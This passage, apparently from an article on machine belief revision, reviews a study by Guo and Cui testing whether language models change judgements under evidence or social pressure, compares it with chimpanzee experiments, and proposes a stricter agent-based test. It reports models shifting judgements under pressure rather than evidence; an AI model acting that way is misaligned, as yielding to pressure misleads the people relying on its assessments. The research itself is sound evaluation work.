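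The results also depended heavily on the comparison message. In a separate analysis, Guo and Cui compared pressure with a message in which the same person encouraged the model to attend to the evidence. Against that message, pressure seemed to push Qwen's judgements in the opposite direction, with a score of −0.13. When the comparison message gave no such encouragement, the score was 0.08.

Some judgements changed without either evidence or pressure. When Guo and Cui asked the same question three times, Llama gave the same judgement each time in only 48.6 per cent of cases, compared with about 98 per cent for Qwen and a third model, Gemma 3 12B. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more consistent, so larger models might do better.

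### Controls that are missing

In the experiments by Schleihauf and colleagues, a stone that explained a rattle led chimpanzees to change their choice more often than a leaf did. Guo and Cui's irrelevant remark is a control similar to the leaf, because it tests whether a model responds to the content of a message or merely to getting one. But their experiment has no equivalent of the stone. Their evidence always favours one answer, so the experiment cannot show whether a model gives up a belief when it is told only that its reason for holding it was bad.

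Their design also lacks two of the other controls used with chimpanzees. It does not present strong and weak evidence in both orders, which would show whether a model follows whatever it read last. It also does not compare new evidence with a repetition of the old, which would show whether a model mistakes a repeated report for additional evidence and becomes more confident.

Researchers can rule out learning from mistakes in earlier trials more easily with models than with animals, because they can start every trial in a new conversation. But a model's training text may have included many stories about faulty instruments and lying witnesses, and perhaps descriptions of the chimpanzee experiments themselves. Researchers can reduce this problem by inventing unfamiliar situations, though they can rarely rule it out.

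A closer equivalent of the chimpanzee test would use an agent that has to act. Suppose one of two computers has a fault, and the agent can restart only one. A monitoring program reports a fault in computer A, while a user vaguely remembers that computer B was slow. On this evidence, the agent should choose A. Before it acts, it learns either that the program reports a fault in A whatever the computer's condition, or that someone recently changed the program's name. Only the first fact should make it switch to B. In other trials, researchers could reverse the order of the two reports, repeat one of them, or have the user insist on a computer without giving a reason. They could also use a probe to see whether a state representing a fault in A changed before the agent chose, and then alter that state to check whether the choice depended on it.
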